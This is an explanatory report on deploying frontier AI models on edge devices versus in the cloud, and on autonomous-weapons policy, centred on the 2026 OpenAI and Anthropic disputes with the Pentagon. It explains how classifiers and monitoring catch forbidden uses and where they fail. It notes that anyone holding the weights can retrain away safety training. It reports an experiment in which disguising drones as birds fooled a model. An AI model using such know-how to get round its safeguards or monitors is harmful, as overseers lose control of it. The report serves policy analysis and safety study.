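# Edge deployment of frontier AI models and lethal autonomous weapons: the risks, and how developers restrict it

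## Edge devices, cloud services and autonomous weapons

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The companies that build such models usually keep them in data centres and sell access over a network. A customer who wants the model to work without a connection needs a copy on a computer at the place of use, such as one in a phone, truck or drone. Engineers call this computer an edge device and running the model on it edge deployment. Some developers do not allow edge deployment of their strongest models. One reason they give is that the computer could be part of a weapon that picks its own targets.

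The clearest case of a developer restricting edge deployment is the agreement that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reached in February 2026 with the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War). It covers use through the cloud and excludes edge devices. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, thinks such a limit is not enough, while the Pentagon objects to suppliers setting these limits at all. Much of the dispute is about which computer runs the model and what US policy counts as an autonomous weapon.

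### One request, in the cloud and on a local device

A trained model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Using them to compute an output from an input is called inference, and anyone with a usable copy of the weights and enough computing power can do it.

When a military analyst asks a cloud-hosted model which of twenty drone photographs show a missile launcher, the question and the photographs travel over a network to a data centre. The service checks whether the account may use the model. A classifier, a separate and usually much smaller program, then checks the input for forbidden uses. The model produces an answer, a second classifier checks it, and the service sends it back to the analyst. The service also logs the exchange, and staff or other programs can later search the logs for patterns that no single request would reveal. Services differ in the details, but this is the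 usual order.

Developers call the safeguards around a model its safety stack: classifiers, monitoring, access rules, and training that makes the model refuse some requests. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) commits the company to operating that stack itself, "including running and updating classifiers". Updating matters because a developer that learns of a way around a classifier can change the classifier for every user by the next day. The developer can also suspend an account or withdraw the model.

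If a copy of the same model runs on a computer in the analyst's vehicle, it gives the same answer without the question leaving the vehicle. The developer no longer runs the model, the input and output classifiers or the log, as it did in the cloud. The classifiers run only if the developer supplied them and the computer's owner leaves them on. Any log stays in the vehicle. Safety training is part of the weights, so it comes with the copy, but someone who holds the weights can remove it with further training. A better classifier reaches the vehicle only if the owner installs it.

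Armies still have good reasons to want a local copy. *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites Ukraine, where both sides jam radio links and often cut front-line units off from their headquarters. A drone that relies on a distant server is useless once it loses its link. Local inference is also faster, and a unit that transmits less is harder to locate. Most models run this way today are small and specialised, compressed to fit the device's own processors.

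### Four places a model can run

The public cloud and the drone are the two ends of a range, and a good deal of military computing happens in between.

| Where the model runs | Who operates the computers | The developer's access | What happens if outside links fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own cloud | The developer or a hosting company | Continuous | Users lose the model |
| A classified government cloud | A cloud provider or an agency | Whatever the contract and security clearances allow | The model runs on, but only for users who can still reach the data centre |
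| A customer's offline server | The customer | None, unless the customer grants it | The model keeps working on site |
| A computer inside a vehicle or weapon | The customer | None during use | The model keeps working wherever the vehicle or weapon goes |

In a classified cloud, the model still runs in a data centre and users reach it over a network. But classified networks are often air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the public internet, so a developer cannot monitor the model from its own offices in the usual way. OpenAI's agreement is for classified use, and OpenAI relies on staff with security clearances as well as its safety stack.

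CSIS counts small local servers as edge computing, alongside processors built into devices. An offline server might be in a headquarters basement or on a ship, far from any weapon. OpenAI's published account does not define "edge devices", though the term "cloud-only" would seem to exclude a customer's offline server too. Once a model is on such a server, the developer no longer controls its weights. A model runs on a weapon itself only if someone installs a copy there, so a rule against offline copies covers far more than weapons.

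### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Department of Defense sets out its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive was first issued in 2012, and the current version dates from January 25, 2023. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The 2023 text still matters most for the dispute with the AI companies because OpenAI's contract cites it by date.

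Under that text, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator", even if a supervisor can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may perform other tasks itself, such as tracking possible targets, timing the shot and steering the final approach. A specific target group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not all tanks of a given model.

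Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, gave Schneider examples in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. The Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun on warships. When too many missiles are coming in, an operator can switch on an algorithm that aims and fires without further orders, which makes the gun an autonomous weapon under supervision. A pilot launches a radar-homing missile in the belief that there is an enemy radar ahead. Partway through the flight, the missile switches on its seeker, finds a radar and destroys it. Nobody controls the missile after launch, and Horowitz pointed out that the radar could be on the roof of a school. The directive still treats such missiles as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it likely that the seeker will find only the targets the operator chose.

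Horowitz also described a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and then dives on a target. This one compares its camera feed with images of Russian tanks until it finds a match. The operator has chosen a type of target and an area to search, so the weapon is autonomous under the directive's wording. The missile and the munition both search after launch, so they differ less than their labels suggest.

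The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do and a semi-autonomous one by how the military intends to use it. Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the military fields some weapons that can act fully autonomously as semi-autonomous ones, and that policy alone keeps them in that category. An AI supplier could not tell from the hardware which kind of weapon its model was in.

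The directive sets conditions on both kinds but prohibits neither. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, calls the belief that it bans certain weapons a widespread misperception, both inside and outside the Pentagon. Both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the glossary leaves undefined. The Brennan Center's *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026) says the phrase is loose enough that human decisions about where and how to use a weapon may satisfy it, even if nobody approves each target. Both kinds must also pass realistic testing, and must break off an attack or request new instructions if they cannot keep to the time and area the commander intended.

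Autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three before the military puts them into use. The directive exempts several groups of weapons from this review. These include supervised systems, such as the Phalanx, that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming missiles and other objects, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

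The directive is mostly a procedure for building and fielding weapons. Horowitz told Schneider that human responsibility in battle rests on other rules, above all the law of war, which requires commanders to distinguish fighters from civilians and keep the expected harm proportionate, whatever weapon they use. That is a fair reading of the text, but it assumes that the Pentagon follows its own rules and has enough staff to apply them. The Brennan Center reports that the Pentagon has halved the staff of the office that oversees much of the testing.

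Outside the United States, there is no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* quotes a 2019 report by the International Committee of the Red Cross, which found no clear technical line between automated and autonomous systems and no universal agreement on the terms. In 2011 the British defence ministry reserved "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher level intent and direction". *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, objects that this comes close to requiring a self-aware machine. Perhaps no weapon then in service would have met the British definition, though a ship's gun from the 1980s meets the American one. The American categories also overlap. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* notes that many existing weapons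 fit more than one category, depending on the mode the crew has chosen. Some 130 countries have expressed support for a binding treaty, by Transformer's count, but the United States, Russia and Israel are not among them.

The same confusion affects the argument about AI companies. Horowitz says that about 40 militaries have had autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, while Transformer says that none of the drones now in use or development in Ukraine, the United States and China is fully autonomous yet, because people still take part at some stage. These statements are compatible because the US directive defines an "autonomous weapon system" as one that, after activation, selects and attacks targets with no further human decision, so a weapon can qualify even if people take part before then. The word "fully" comes from the public debate and does not appear in the directive's definitions,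 and Horowitz complained that nobody knows what Anthropic means by "fully autonomous weapons". The directive's term is the closest equivalent in US policy, and the phrase is easiest to understand in that sense.

### The stages of an attack

Military writers call the steps of an attack the kill chain. US doctrine lists six, but five are enough here: find, identify, decide, strike and assess. A drone's camera picks up movement at the edge of a wood (find). An analyst or a program identifies the source as an enemy tank and not a tractor (identify). Someone with authority decides whether to attack, with what, and at what risk to people nearby (decide). A gun crew or a guided munition attacks (strike). The drone flies over again to show what the strike hit and whether the tank still works (assess).

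Several machines can share these tasks. In a typical US operation, according to CSIS, a drone streams video to a command post dozens of miles away, software there scans it for threats, and the post sends target data to the artillery. A model might help at any of these steps, running in a data centre or on an onboard processor.

AI already does a lot of the early work. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which has Claude built in, searches satellite images, drone and sensor data and social media for people and objects of interest. According to the Brennan Center, the military has reportedly used AI in Iran to propose hundreds of targets, rank them and assess whether attacking them would be legal, which comes very close to the decide stage. At the identify stage, Maven's algorithms reportedly recognised a tank about 60 percent of the time in good weather and 30 percent in snow in 2024, though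 figures that old are weak evidence about current models. At the other end of the chain, Transformer reports that the Bumblebee, an AI-guided drone used in Ukraine, can carry out the rest of an attack alone once a person has selected a target.

In the directive's terms, selecting a target is part of the decide stage and engaging it is the strike. The Bumblebee, used as Transformer describes, automates the strike, so it is semi-autonomous. A fully autonomous weapon performs both stages without human involvement after activation. Software that finds and identifies targets and gives a commander a list falls outside the definition, no matter how heavily the commander relies on it, and the directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that this is out of date and that policy should treat the kill chain as a weapon system in its own right.

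### January to March 2026

On January 9, 2026, the Pentagon ordered AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models as a contract term, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic, which had held a Pentagon contract since July 2025, wanted exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and on February 26 it refused to give them up. The next day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to designate the company a "supply chain risk". Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* quotes Anthropic's reply that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position. Within hours OpenAI had its own deal, limited to the cloud, and it published its account of the terms on February 28. In early March the Pentagon made Anthropic's designation official, formally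 excluding the company from defence contracting, and Anthropic challenged it in court.

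## OpenAI's case for keeping its models in the cloud

On February 26, 2026, the evening before the deal, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that he wanted a contract covering all military uses except those "unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments", according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). His examples of the exceptions were domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons. The Pentagon was insisting on "all lawful purposes" and objected above all to a private company telling it how to use AI. It may have found an exception for uses unsuited to the cloud easier to accept, since this sounds like a technical limit rather than a judgment on military operations.

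When OpenAI published its account of the agreement two days later, it listed three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. Keeping the models in the cloud mostly serves the red line on weapons. OpenAI gives cloud-only deployment as one reason it is confident that the Pentagon cannot use its models to power autonomous weapons, but leaves it out of the similar list for mass surveillance. Surveillance software can run in a data centre, so keeping the models in the cloud would do little to prevent it.

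### The argument in four premises

OpenAI and its staff made the argument piecemeal, in a blog post and on social media. At its strongest it goes like this:

1. A weapon that acts alone must run its model on board, because a link to a distant data centre is slow and an enemy can jam it.
2. A model that OpenAI serves only from the cloud is not on board.
3. In the cloud, OpenAI can run classifiers on the requests, update them, and so detect forbidden uses.
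4. On hardware that someone else controls, OpenAI loses that ability.

If the first two premises are true, no weapon that acts alone can run on OpenAI's models. The other two concern every other forbidden use, which OpenAI has a chance of catching only while it runs the model itself. Each pair can hold even if the other fails. OpenAI might still notice the requests if an engineer found a way to steer a weapon from a data centre. Even if the classifiers missed them all, the weapon would have no model on board if it lost its link.

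The first premise of OpenAI's case is that "Autonomous systems require inference at the edge," as Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, wrote in a post on X quoted by Hiebert in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI but was giving personal opinions, wrote in Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) that the main selling point of autonomous drones is that they evade jamming, which requires a model on the device. Speed also matters, because a drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 30 metres while it waits one second for an answer. CSIS, which has no stake in OpenAI's contract, makes the same point about jamming and adds that edge AI lets drone swarms coordinate.

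So the premise is well supported for drones near a front line. But it concerns communication links, whereas the Pentagon defines autonomous weapons by the role of their operators. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on Astral Codex Ten by anonymous readers of the blog, objects that an AI in the cloud could steer a weapon remotely, much as a human pilot steers a drone.

Barak went further, calling a general-purpose frontier model "an extremely poor fit" for directing a weapon and doubting that a cloud-based model powering a killer drone "was ever a real possibility". This supports OpenAI's argument, but if nobody could have used the cloud service that way, the Pentagon gave up very little by agreeing not to.

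The second premise is nearly true by definition. The Pentagon reaches the models through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another over a network, and the weights stay in the data centre. Mulligan concluded that the models therefore "cannot be integrated directly into weapons systems, sensors, or other operational hardware". The word "directly" matters because software on a vehicle can still send requests to an API while it has a connection.

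In support of the third premise, OpenAI says its set-up will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines. According to Kahn's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (2026), the system is meant to refuse any request that a classifier flags as a likely breach. A source told Axios that OpenAI also wanted to keep strengthening its monitoring as it learned from real use.

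Barak concedes that no safety stack is perfect but argues that an imperfect one is enough against mass surveillance, because surveillance on that scale takes a great many requests. Even if a classifier catches only one forbidden request in a hundred, the chance that it misses all of a thousand such requests is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000, provided its misses are independent of each other. The argument is much weaker for weapons, because a single strike might take only a handful of requests, and the same classifier would probably miss all of them. For autonomous weapons, then, OpenAI depends heavily on the first two premises, or on a much better classifier.

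OpenAI's own conduct supports the fourth premise. In August 2025 it released two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how staff first retrained the larger model, as an attacker might, to see whether it could become dangerous in biology and chemistry or in hacking. The retrained model did not reach the level that OpenAI calls "High" in either area. A developer would have little reason to run such a test if the safety training in a downloaded copy were hard to undo. The release also shows that OpenAI has no general objection to people running its models locally. Its February limit applies to what it supplies to the Pentagon for classified work.

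### The layers of the agreement

OpenAI describes the agreement as several layers of protection: cloud-only service, the safety stack, cleared staff and the contract.

Under the first layer, OpenAI decides which models the Pentagon gets and where they run. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Altman told staff this on the afternoon of February 27 and ruled out "edge systems", a category that could include aircraft and drones. OpenAI says it avoids edge devices because on them "there could be a possibility of usage for autonomous lethal weapons", without claiming that many of them are weapons. A blanket rule prevents some harmless uses, such as a maintenance assistant on a ship that has lost its satellite link. But it means OpenAI never has to work out which computers belong to a weapon, which a supplier usually could not do.

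The safety stack is harder to assess. Goldman reports an important promise that the government will not force OpenAI to make the model comply if it refuses a task. According to Kahn, besides using classifiers, OpenAI may retrain its models so that they do not easily follow instructions that cross a red line. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over the safety stack.

Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI may use that discretion to block something lawful. The contract lets the Pentagon use the models for all lawful purposes, and US law permits some autonomous weapons. Astral Codex Ten argues that OpenAI's methods could work only if its safeguards may block certain lawful uses, and calls it strange that the company never published the clause that would guarantee this. Altman seems to expect the safeguards to get in the Pentagon's way at times. According to Business Today's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman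 addresses staff over Pentagon deal* (2026), he told staff in early March that he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them".

More of the contract came out in September 2026, when a freedom-of-information lawsuit produced over 400 pages of Pentagon AI contracts. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that OpenAI's amendment of February 27 has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out entirely. The papers released for Google and xAI have no such section, but this is weak evidence that OpenAI got something its rivals did not, because The Intercept was still waiting for the contracts that cover those companies' work on classified networks.

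The third layer is staff with security clearances. OpenAI promised engineers to help the government and safety researchers "in the loop", which are different jobs. Under the February 27 amendment, the engineers help government employees set up and use the system, and OpenAI may send them to "warfighting support settings" such as combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in each region. An engineer there might well notice a forbidden use, but OpenAI has not published any term that would let them stop it. On March 3 Altman told staff that the Pentagon would listen to the company's technical expertise but did not want its opinion on whether particular military actions were good ideas. "You do not get to make operational decisions," he said, according to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*.

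The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) casts doubt on whether a few experts could oversee an organisation with more than 2 million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian staff. A few experts could not watch that many people themselves, but oversight would be more feasible if software searched the logs and the experts reviewed only what it flagged. That is presumably the plan, though OpenAI has not explained it.

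The last layer is the contract, which bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control. OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the government broke the terms. Kahn reports that Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, publicly described the restrictions beyond "all lawful purposes" as "window dressing". Mulligan replied to critics on LinkedIn that "deployment architecture matters more than contract language", as quoted in Powered by AI's *OpenAI reveals more details about its agreement with the Pentagon*, which carries a TechCrunch story.

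Given the four premises, her ranking is reasonable. If the model were installed on a drone, the contract would still apply, but OpenAI could no longer run the classifiers and its staff would have no live requests to examine. The drawback is that OpenAI is asking people to put most of their trust in the parts of the agreement it has described least.

These layers don't keep OpenAI's models out of the kill chain altogether. Barak expects the models may eventually help people select targets, calls that "a very heavy burden", and wants very extensive testing first. OpenAI plans to start with the least risky and most familiar work.

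### Why OpenAI also refuses to supply models without guardrails

In the February post, OpenAI also says it will not give the Pentagon "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. This is separate from its refusal to deploy models on edge devices, because it concerns what a model will do when asked rather than where it runs.

Military customers have a reason to want fewer guardrails. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) gives an example of the consumer version of ChatGPT declining to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, a response that would be useless to an intelligence officer with a lawful task. OpenAI acknowledges the pressure to loosen its guardrails but says it remains unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards to enhance performance on national security work".

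OpenAI argues that if a model has no safeguards, the only limit left is the usage policy, a written rule about what customers may do. "Usage policies, on their own, are not a guarantee of anything," Mulligan said in the exchange that Kahn reports. She added that Anthropic's existing classified deployments had "reduced or removed safety guardrails" and so relied mainly on such policies. This is a competitor's description, given on a weekend when OpenAI needed to explain why its own deal was better.

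The third premise of OpenAI's argument depends on OpenAI refusing both to remove its safeguards and to deploy its models on edge devices. If OpenAI served a model from its cloud without safety training or classifiers, it could still keep logs and suspend accounts, but the model would answer whatever the user asked, and OpenAI would learn of a forbidden use only afterwards, if at all. If it put a fully safety-trained model on a computer in a vehicle, the model would refuse forbidden requests at first, but the owner could then train the refusals away.

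A document from the lawsuit has raised some doubt about OpenAI's refusal to provide "guardrails off" models. The document, a version of the contract amendment, lists "OpenAI Mission Models" among the things OpenAI must deliver and defines them as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was a Pentagon draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed contract does not contain it. A Pentagon spokesperson also said that the phrase is in no active contract with OpenAI.

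A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and some days after that said it was not the final text. The Intercept, which is separately suing OpenAI over copyright, had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. The amendment that OpenAI signed on February 27 has the same heading about testing and refining "Mission Models", but everything beneath it is blacked out.

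OpenAI's account is plausible, since drafts do end up in the wrong file, and both parties to the contract now agree on it. Even the disputed wording would not prove that OpenAI had switched off its safeguards, because a model could refuse very few military requests and still run behind classifiers that block the forbidden ones. But Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that the phrase likely means "little or no safeguards". The document does establish that someone at the Pentagon wanted a more compliant model, which makes OpenAI's refusal meaningful.

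### The July 2026 principles

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI published the National Security Principles, a general policy for its work with governments. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) applies them to current and future partnerships, including its existing work for the Pentagon, and calls the February restrictions "consistent with" the principles.

Under the principles, OpenAI does not support systems that find, choose and attack targets on their own unless people have given "appropriate levels of human authorization" and set limits on how the system operates. People must make informed decisions beforehand about the type of target, how long and over what area the system may operate, and the constraints on it, but OpenAI does not ask for a human decision "on every discrete system action". OpenAI does not rule out help with targeting. Systems that automate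 much of the targeting process get "heightened scrutiny", and reviewers are to consider how close the system comes to the use of force and whether people can effectively manage it.

Horowitz's tank-hunting loitering munition counts as an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09 because nobody approves each tank as a target. The July principles seem to allow it if the operator's choices are informed and the limits are tight enough, but the February red line, "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", seems to forbid it.

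The February agreement and the principles could be consistent in either of two ways. OpenAI may mean something narrower by "autonomous weapons" than the directive does, or the agreement may be stricter than the principles require. If the agreement is stricter, a later contract could be looser and still comply with the principles.

The principles are more demanding than the February post in one respect, because they require human judgment to be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal". OpenAI recognises that reviewers may defer to a system's output or have no time to check it. An officer who spends only a few seconds approving each target on a machine's list would presumably fail that standard, even though a human was in the loop.

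In the text, OpenAI describes layered safeguards, such as contractual restrictions and specifications of how a model should behave, and lets the choice among them depend partly on feasibility. It accepts that its own visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings. The text does not include the words "cloud" or "edge", or the refusal to supply models without guardrails.

One innocent explanation is that the principles also cover police work and cyber defence for allied governments, and a policy that broad may well state aims and leave the engineering to each contract. Still, OpenAI's reasoning about oversight has changed. In February it stressed that it could verify the red lines independently. In July it wrote that powerful systems should not go where "no appropriate actor" can oversee them. For risky deployments, it expects oversight to come primarily from government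 officials, supported by technical tools such as audit logs and misuse classifiers where the risk warrants them. An offline server audited by military inspectors might meet the July condition, though it would not have met the February one.

As far as outsiders can tell, the cloud-only limit is a term of one agreement and would not bind OpenAI in the next. That may matter fairly soon, because the February amendment expanded a two-year contract from the summer of 2025, which would run out in mid-2027 unless the parties have extended it. OpenAI says that its decisions in particular cases will build up into something like case law, and that the principles may change with experience. It promises to share those precedents "with the company", so the public might not hear of an exception for edge devices.

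OpenAI's later statements have not settled the matter. In September, its spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects all three red lines, but he did not mention where the models run. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still relied on the July announcement for the company's position, including its support for laws on the highest-risk military uses of AI. The article left open which uses OpenAI wants Congress to regulate.

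## Anthropic's case for a ban on use wherever the model runs

Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out certain uses of Claude, wherever the model ran. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the reasons on February 26, 2026, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, meaning those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging ...". He added that such weapons would need oversight and guardrails "which don't exist today". But he considers partially autonomous weapons "like those used today in Ukraine" vital to the defence of democracy, and wrote that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense".

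Anthropic's position amounts to asking for a delay. The day after the statement, Amodei said in an interview that Anthropic was "not categorically against" fully autonomous weapons and accepted 98 or 99 percent of what the Pentagon wanted to do, according to CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, interprets the position similarly in The Argument's *Anthropic is somehow both too dangerous to allow and essential*, where he suggests Amodei thinks that weapons controlled by frontier AI will become essential sooner than most people realise, but that today's models are not ready.

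### Why Anthropic restricts the use and not the place

A developer who thinks a model is too unreliable to choose targets has the same reason to forbid that use in a data centre as on a drone. If Claude mistakes a tractor for a tank, the mistake comes from the weights and the picture, so it would be the same on either computer. Running the model in the cloud gives the developer a chance to notice what the customer is doing, but it does not make the model better at telling tractors from tanks.

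The objection about oversight also applies wherever the model runs. Amodei asked CBS to imagine ten million drones coordinated by one person or a small group. Armies hold people to account through a chain of command, which assumes that each soldier uses common sense. With the drones, he said, someone has to settle "who is holding the button and who can say no". Better engineering would not resolve this, because a drone army that never hit the wrong target would still give a few people a great deal of power, even if every drone took its orders from the cloud.

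The two companies' rules therefore forbid different things in practice. A cloud-only rule excludes running a model on a munition to guide it to a target that a person has picked, but Anthropic's exception for fully autonomous weapons does not cover that use. A cloud model that picked targets for drones over a radio link would satisfy the cloud-only rule and break Anthropic's, although OpenAI's separate red line on directing autonomous weapons should also forbid it. Anthropic also holds that there is no sharp line between cloud and edge on a modern battlefield, which would make a model's location a poor basis for a rule.

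A ban on a use is harder to enforce than a ban on edge deployment. A developer can keep a model off drones by not handing over the weights, but it has to monitor customers to find out what they do with the model's answers. Anthropic also says it has no remote off switch for Claude in classified systems. Its ban therefore depends heavily on the Pentagon keeping its word, the same weakness that Mulligan of OpenAI saw in usage policies.

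Where a model runs affects its reliability in one way, because a computer on a vehicle or drone often has room only for a small or compressed model. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on tactical decisions in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. The small models designed for edge devices broke the law of war at rates approaching 70 percent, while the best closed models mostly complied. All the models got much worse as the researchers removed information from the scenarios. These results justify extra caution about edge devices, but they don't justify less caution about models in the cloud.

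### What makes a model unreliable

Amodei told CBS that AI models have "a basic unpredictability" that nobody has solved. As examples of what could go wrong, he said a weapon might shoot a civilian or fire on its own side. Several technical arguments support this concern, and most of them apply to any system that learns from examples.

A model's accuracy can fall quickly when its input differs from the examples it learned from, sometimes even when the difference would seem irrelevant to a person. Engineers call this brittleness. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a weapon whose makers train it on many landscapes but test it only in temperate Europe. As they fix the problems they find, they tune the model to European conditions, and it may get worse in the tropics without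 anyone noticing.

*Beyond Benchmarks*, by Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) at TNO, a Dutch research institute, reports a large drop of this kind. They used a vision-language model, a program that relates pictures to text, to classify 289 images of military vehicles from three videos shot in Ukraine. It was right 81 percent of the time on one video, 88 percent on another and 45 percent on the third. They attribute the spread to the quality of the video. The model was much smaller than a frontier model and had no special training for the task, so the spread matters more than the figures. Someone who had tested it only on the first two videos would not have expected the drop on the third.

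Testers also lack pictures of the conditions they most need to test. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) covers 15 types of military vehicle, but found public images of camouflaged ones for only seven. It had 69 images of multi-spectral camouflage. Even if a model got all 69 right, its true error rate could be as high as about 4 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Armies have better collections than the public does, but they cannot collect data from a war before it starts.

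A model's mistakes are also hard to spot, because it often reports the same confidence in a wrong answer as in a right one. A human supervisor who sees only a label on a screen cannot tell which labels are likely to be wrong.

An enemy makes all this worse by looking for inputs that fool the model. A test on randomly chosen pictures measures how often the model errs by chance, but an enemy who finds one trick that works can use it every time, against every drone that runs the same model.

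### Two experiments

*Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents* (Navaratnarajah, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as pilots of a simulated drone. Each mission began with a single instruction, such as to read a car's license plate or drop a package next to a tent. At every step, the model saw the latest images from the drone's camera and chose a direction and distance. It also had to decide when the mission was complete. Most missions allowed 20 steps, and each model flew the 30 test missions three times.

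The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded in 34.8 percent of missions. Claude Opus 4.6, from around the time of the dispute, succeeded in 3.3 percent. People succeeded in 84.4 percent when flying with a keyboard and 70.0 percent when using the models' clumsy step-by-step interface, though only five people took part in total. Some models signaled completion within a few steps, while still far from the target. Others arrived but misidentified what was in view, for example labeling a rhino as an elephant. None of the missions involved weapons, and nobody was trying to deceive the drone.

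Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026) did add deception in *Consensus Within, Competition Between*. In their simulation, four defending drones had to stop four intruders from reaching a protected area that a bird and two civilian drones were also crossing. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which they describe as near the frontier, received each object's picture, position and speed. In one version, one copy of the model commanded all the defenders. In the other, each defender had its own copy and bid for targets.

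At first the model did well. It never lost a defender to a bird or civilian drone, and it ignored intruders in only 16 percent of its decisions as commander and 1 percent in the bidding version. Then the researchers replaced the pictures of the intruders with pictures of drones built from stuffed birds. The model now ignored intruders in 61 percent of its decisions as commander and 59 percent in the bidding version, and the number destroyed across both versions fell from 34 out of 40 to 6. The disguise was poor. Two of the four pictures showed the bird in someone's hand, one showed it on an office desk, and the intruders often flew faster than any bird can.

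A one-sentence warning that some intruders might be disguised as birds cut the rates to 25 percent and zero. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, still gave up on or neglected about half of the intruders after the same warning. The result is encouraging for stronger models, but the warning named the exact trick, which a real enemy would not reveal. Ullah and colleagues ran only five starting positions for each version and used reference pictures instead of a camera feed, so the percentages are rough. The error in their game let attackers through. They did not test harmless objects made to look like attackers, which would be closer to what Amodei fears.

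Developers have since surpassed the models in the drone-pilot study with much newer ones such as GPT-6.1 Sol, but other tests from late 2026 suggest that vision is still a weak point. In one of these tests, a set of interactive spatial puzzles called *TuringSpace* (2026), the best frontier model scored 74.1 percent, compared with 94.1 percent for people. Perception errors caused 57.1 percent of the failures of the three strongest models tested, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

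### Human error, progress and testing

Soldiers also shoot civilians and their own side by mistake, so showing that a model errs is not enough to justify a ban. The fair comparison is with whatever would otherwise make the decision, which may be a much simpler machine. US policy already permits Horowitz's radar-homing missile, which cannot recognise a school, while a frontier model might be able to.

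A defender of Anthropic's position could answer that a simple weapon is easier to predict. Simmons-Edler and colleagues make this point about the Harpy, an Israeli drone from the late 1980s that homes in on radar. A commander can learn what such a weapon will do and avoid using it where that would be disastrous, which is much harder with a general-purpose model. A thousand drones running the same model may also all make the same error, whereas human errors vary from soldier to soldier.

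Still, Anthropic has not published a comparison of Claude with soldiers or existing weapons, which would settle the matter. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit over the supply-chain designation, states that the company has never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and lacks confidence that it would work reliably or safely. That is a respectable reason for a supplier to refuse a sale, but evidence that Claude would do worse than a soldier or an existing weapon would be stronger.

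Good evidence supports the reply that models are improving quickly. In the drone-pilot study, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 8.9 percent of missions and its successor completed 34.8 percent. Google's robotics model went from zero to 32.2 percent in one version. In February 2026, The Argument called Claude one of the worst of the major labs' models at visual and spatial tasks. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest spatial-reasoning score, 82.5 out of 100, in *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026), a comparison of models controlling robots.

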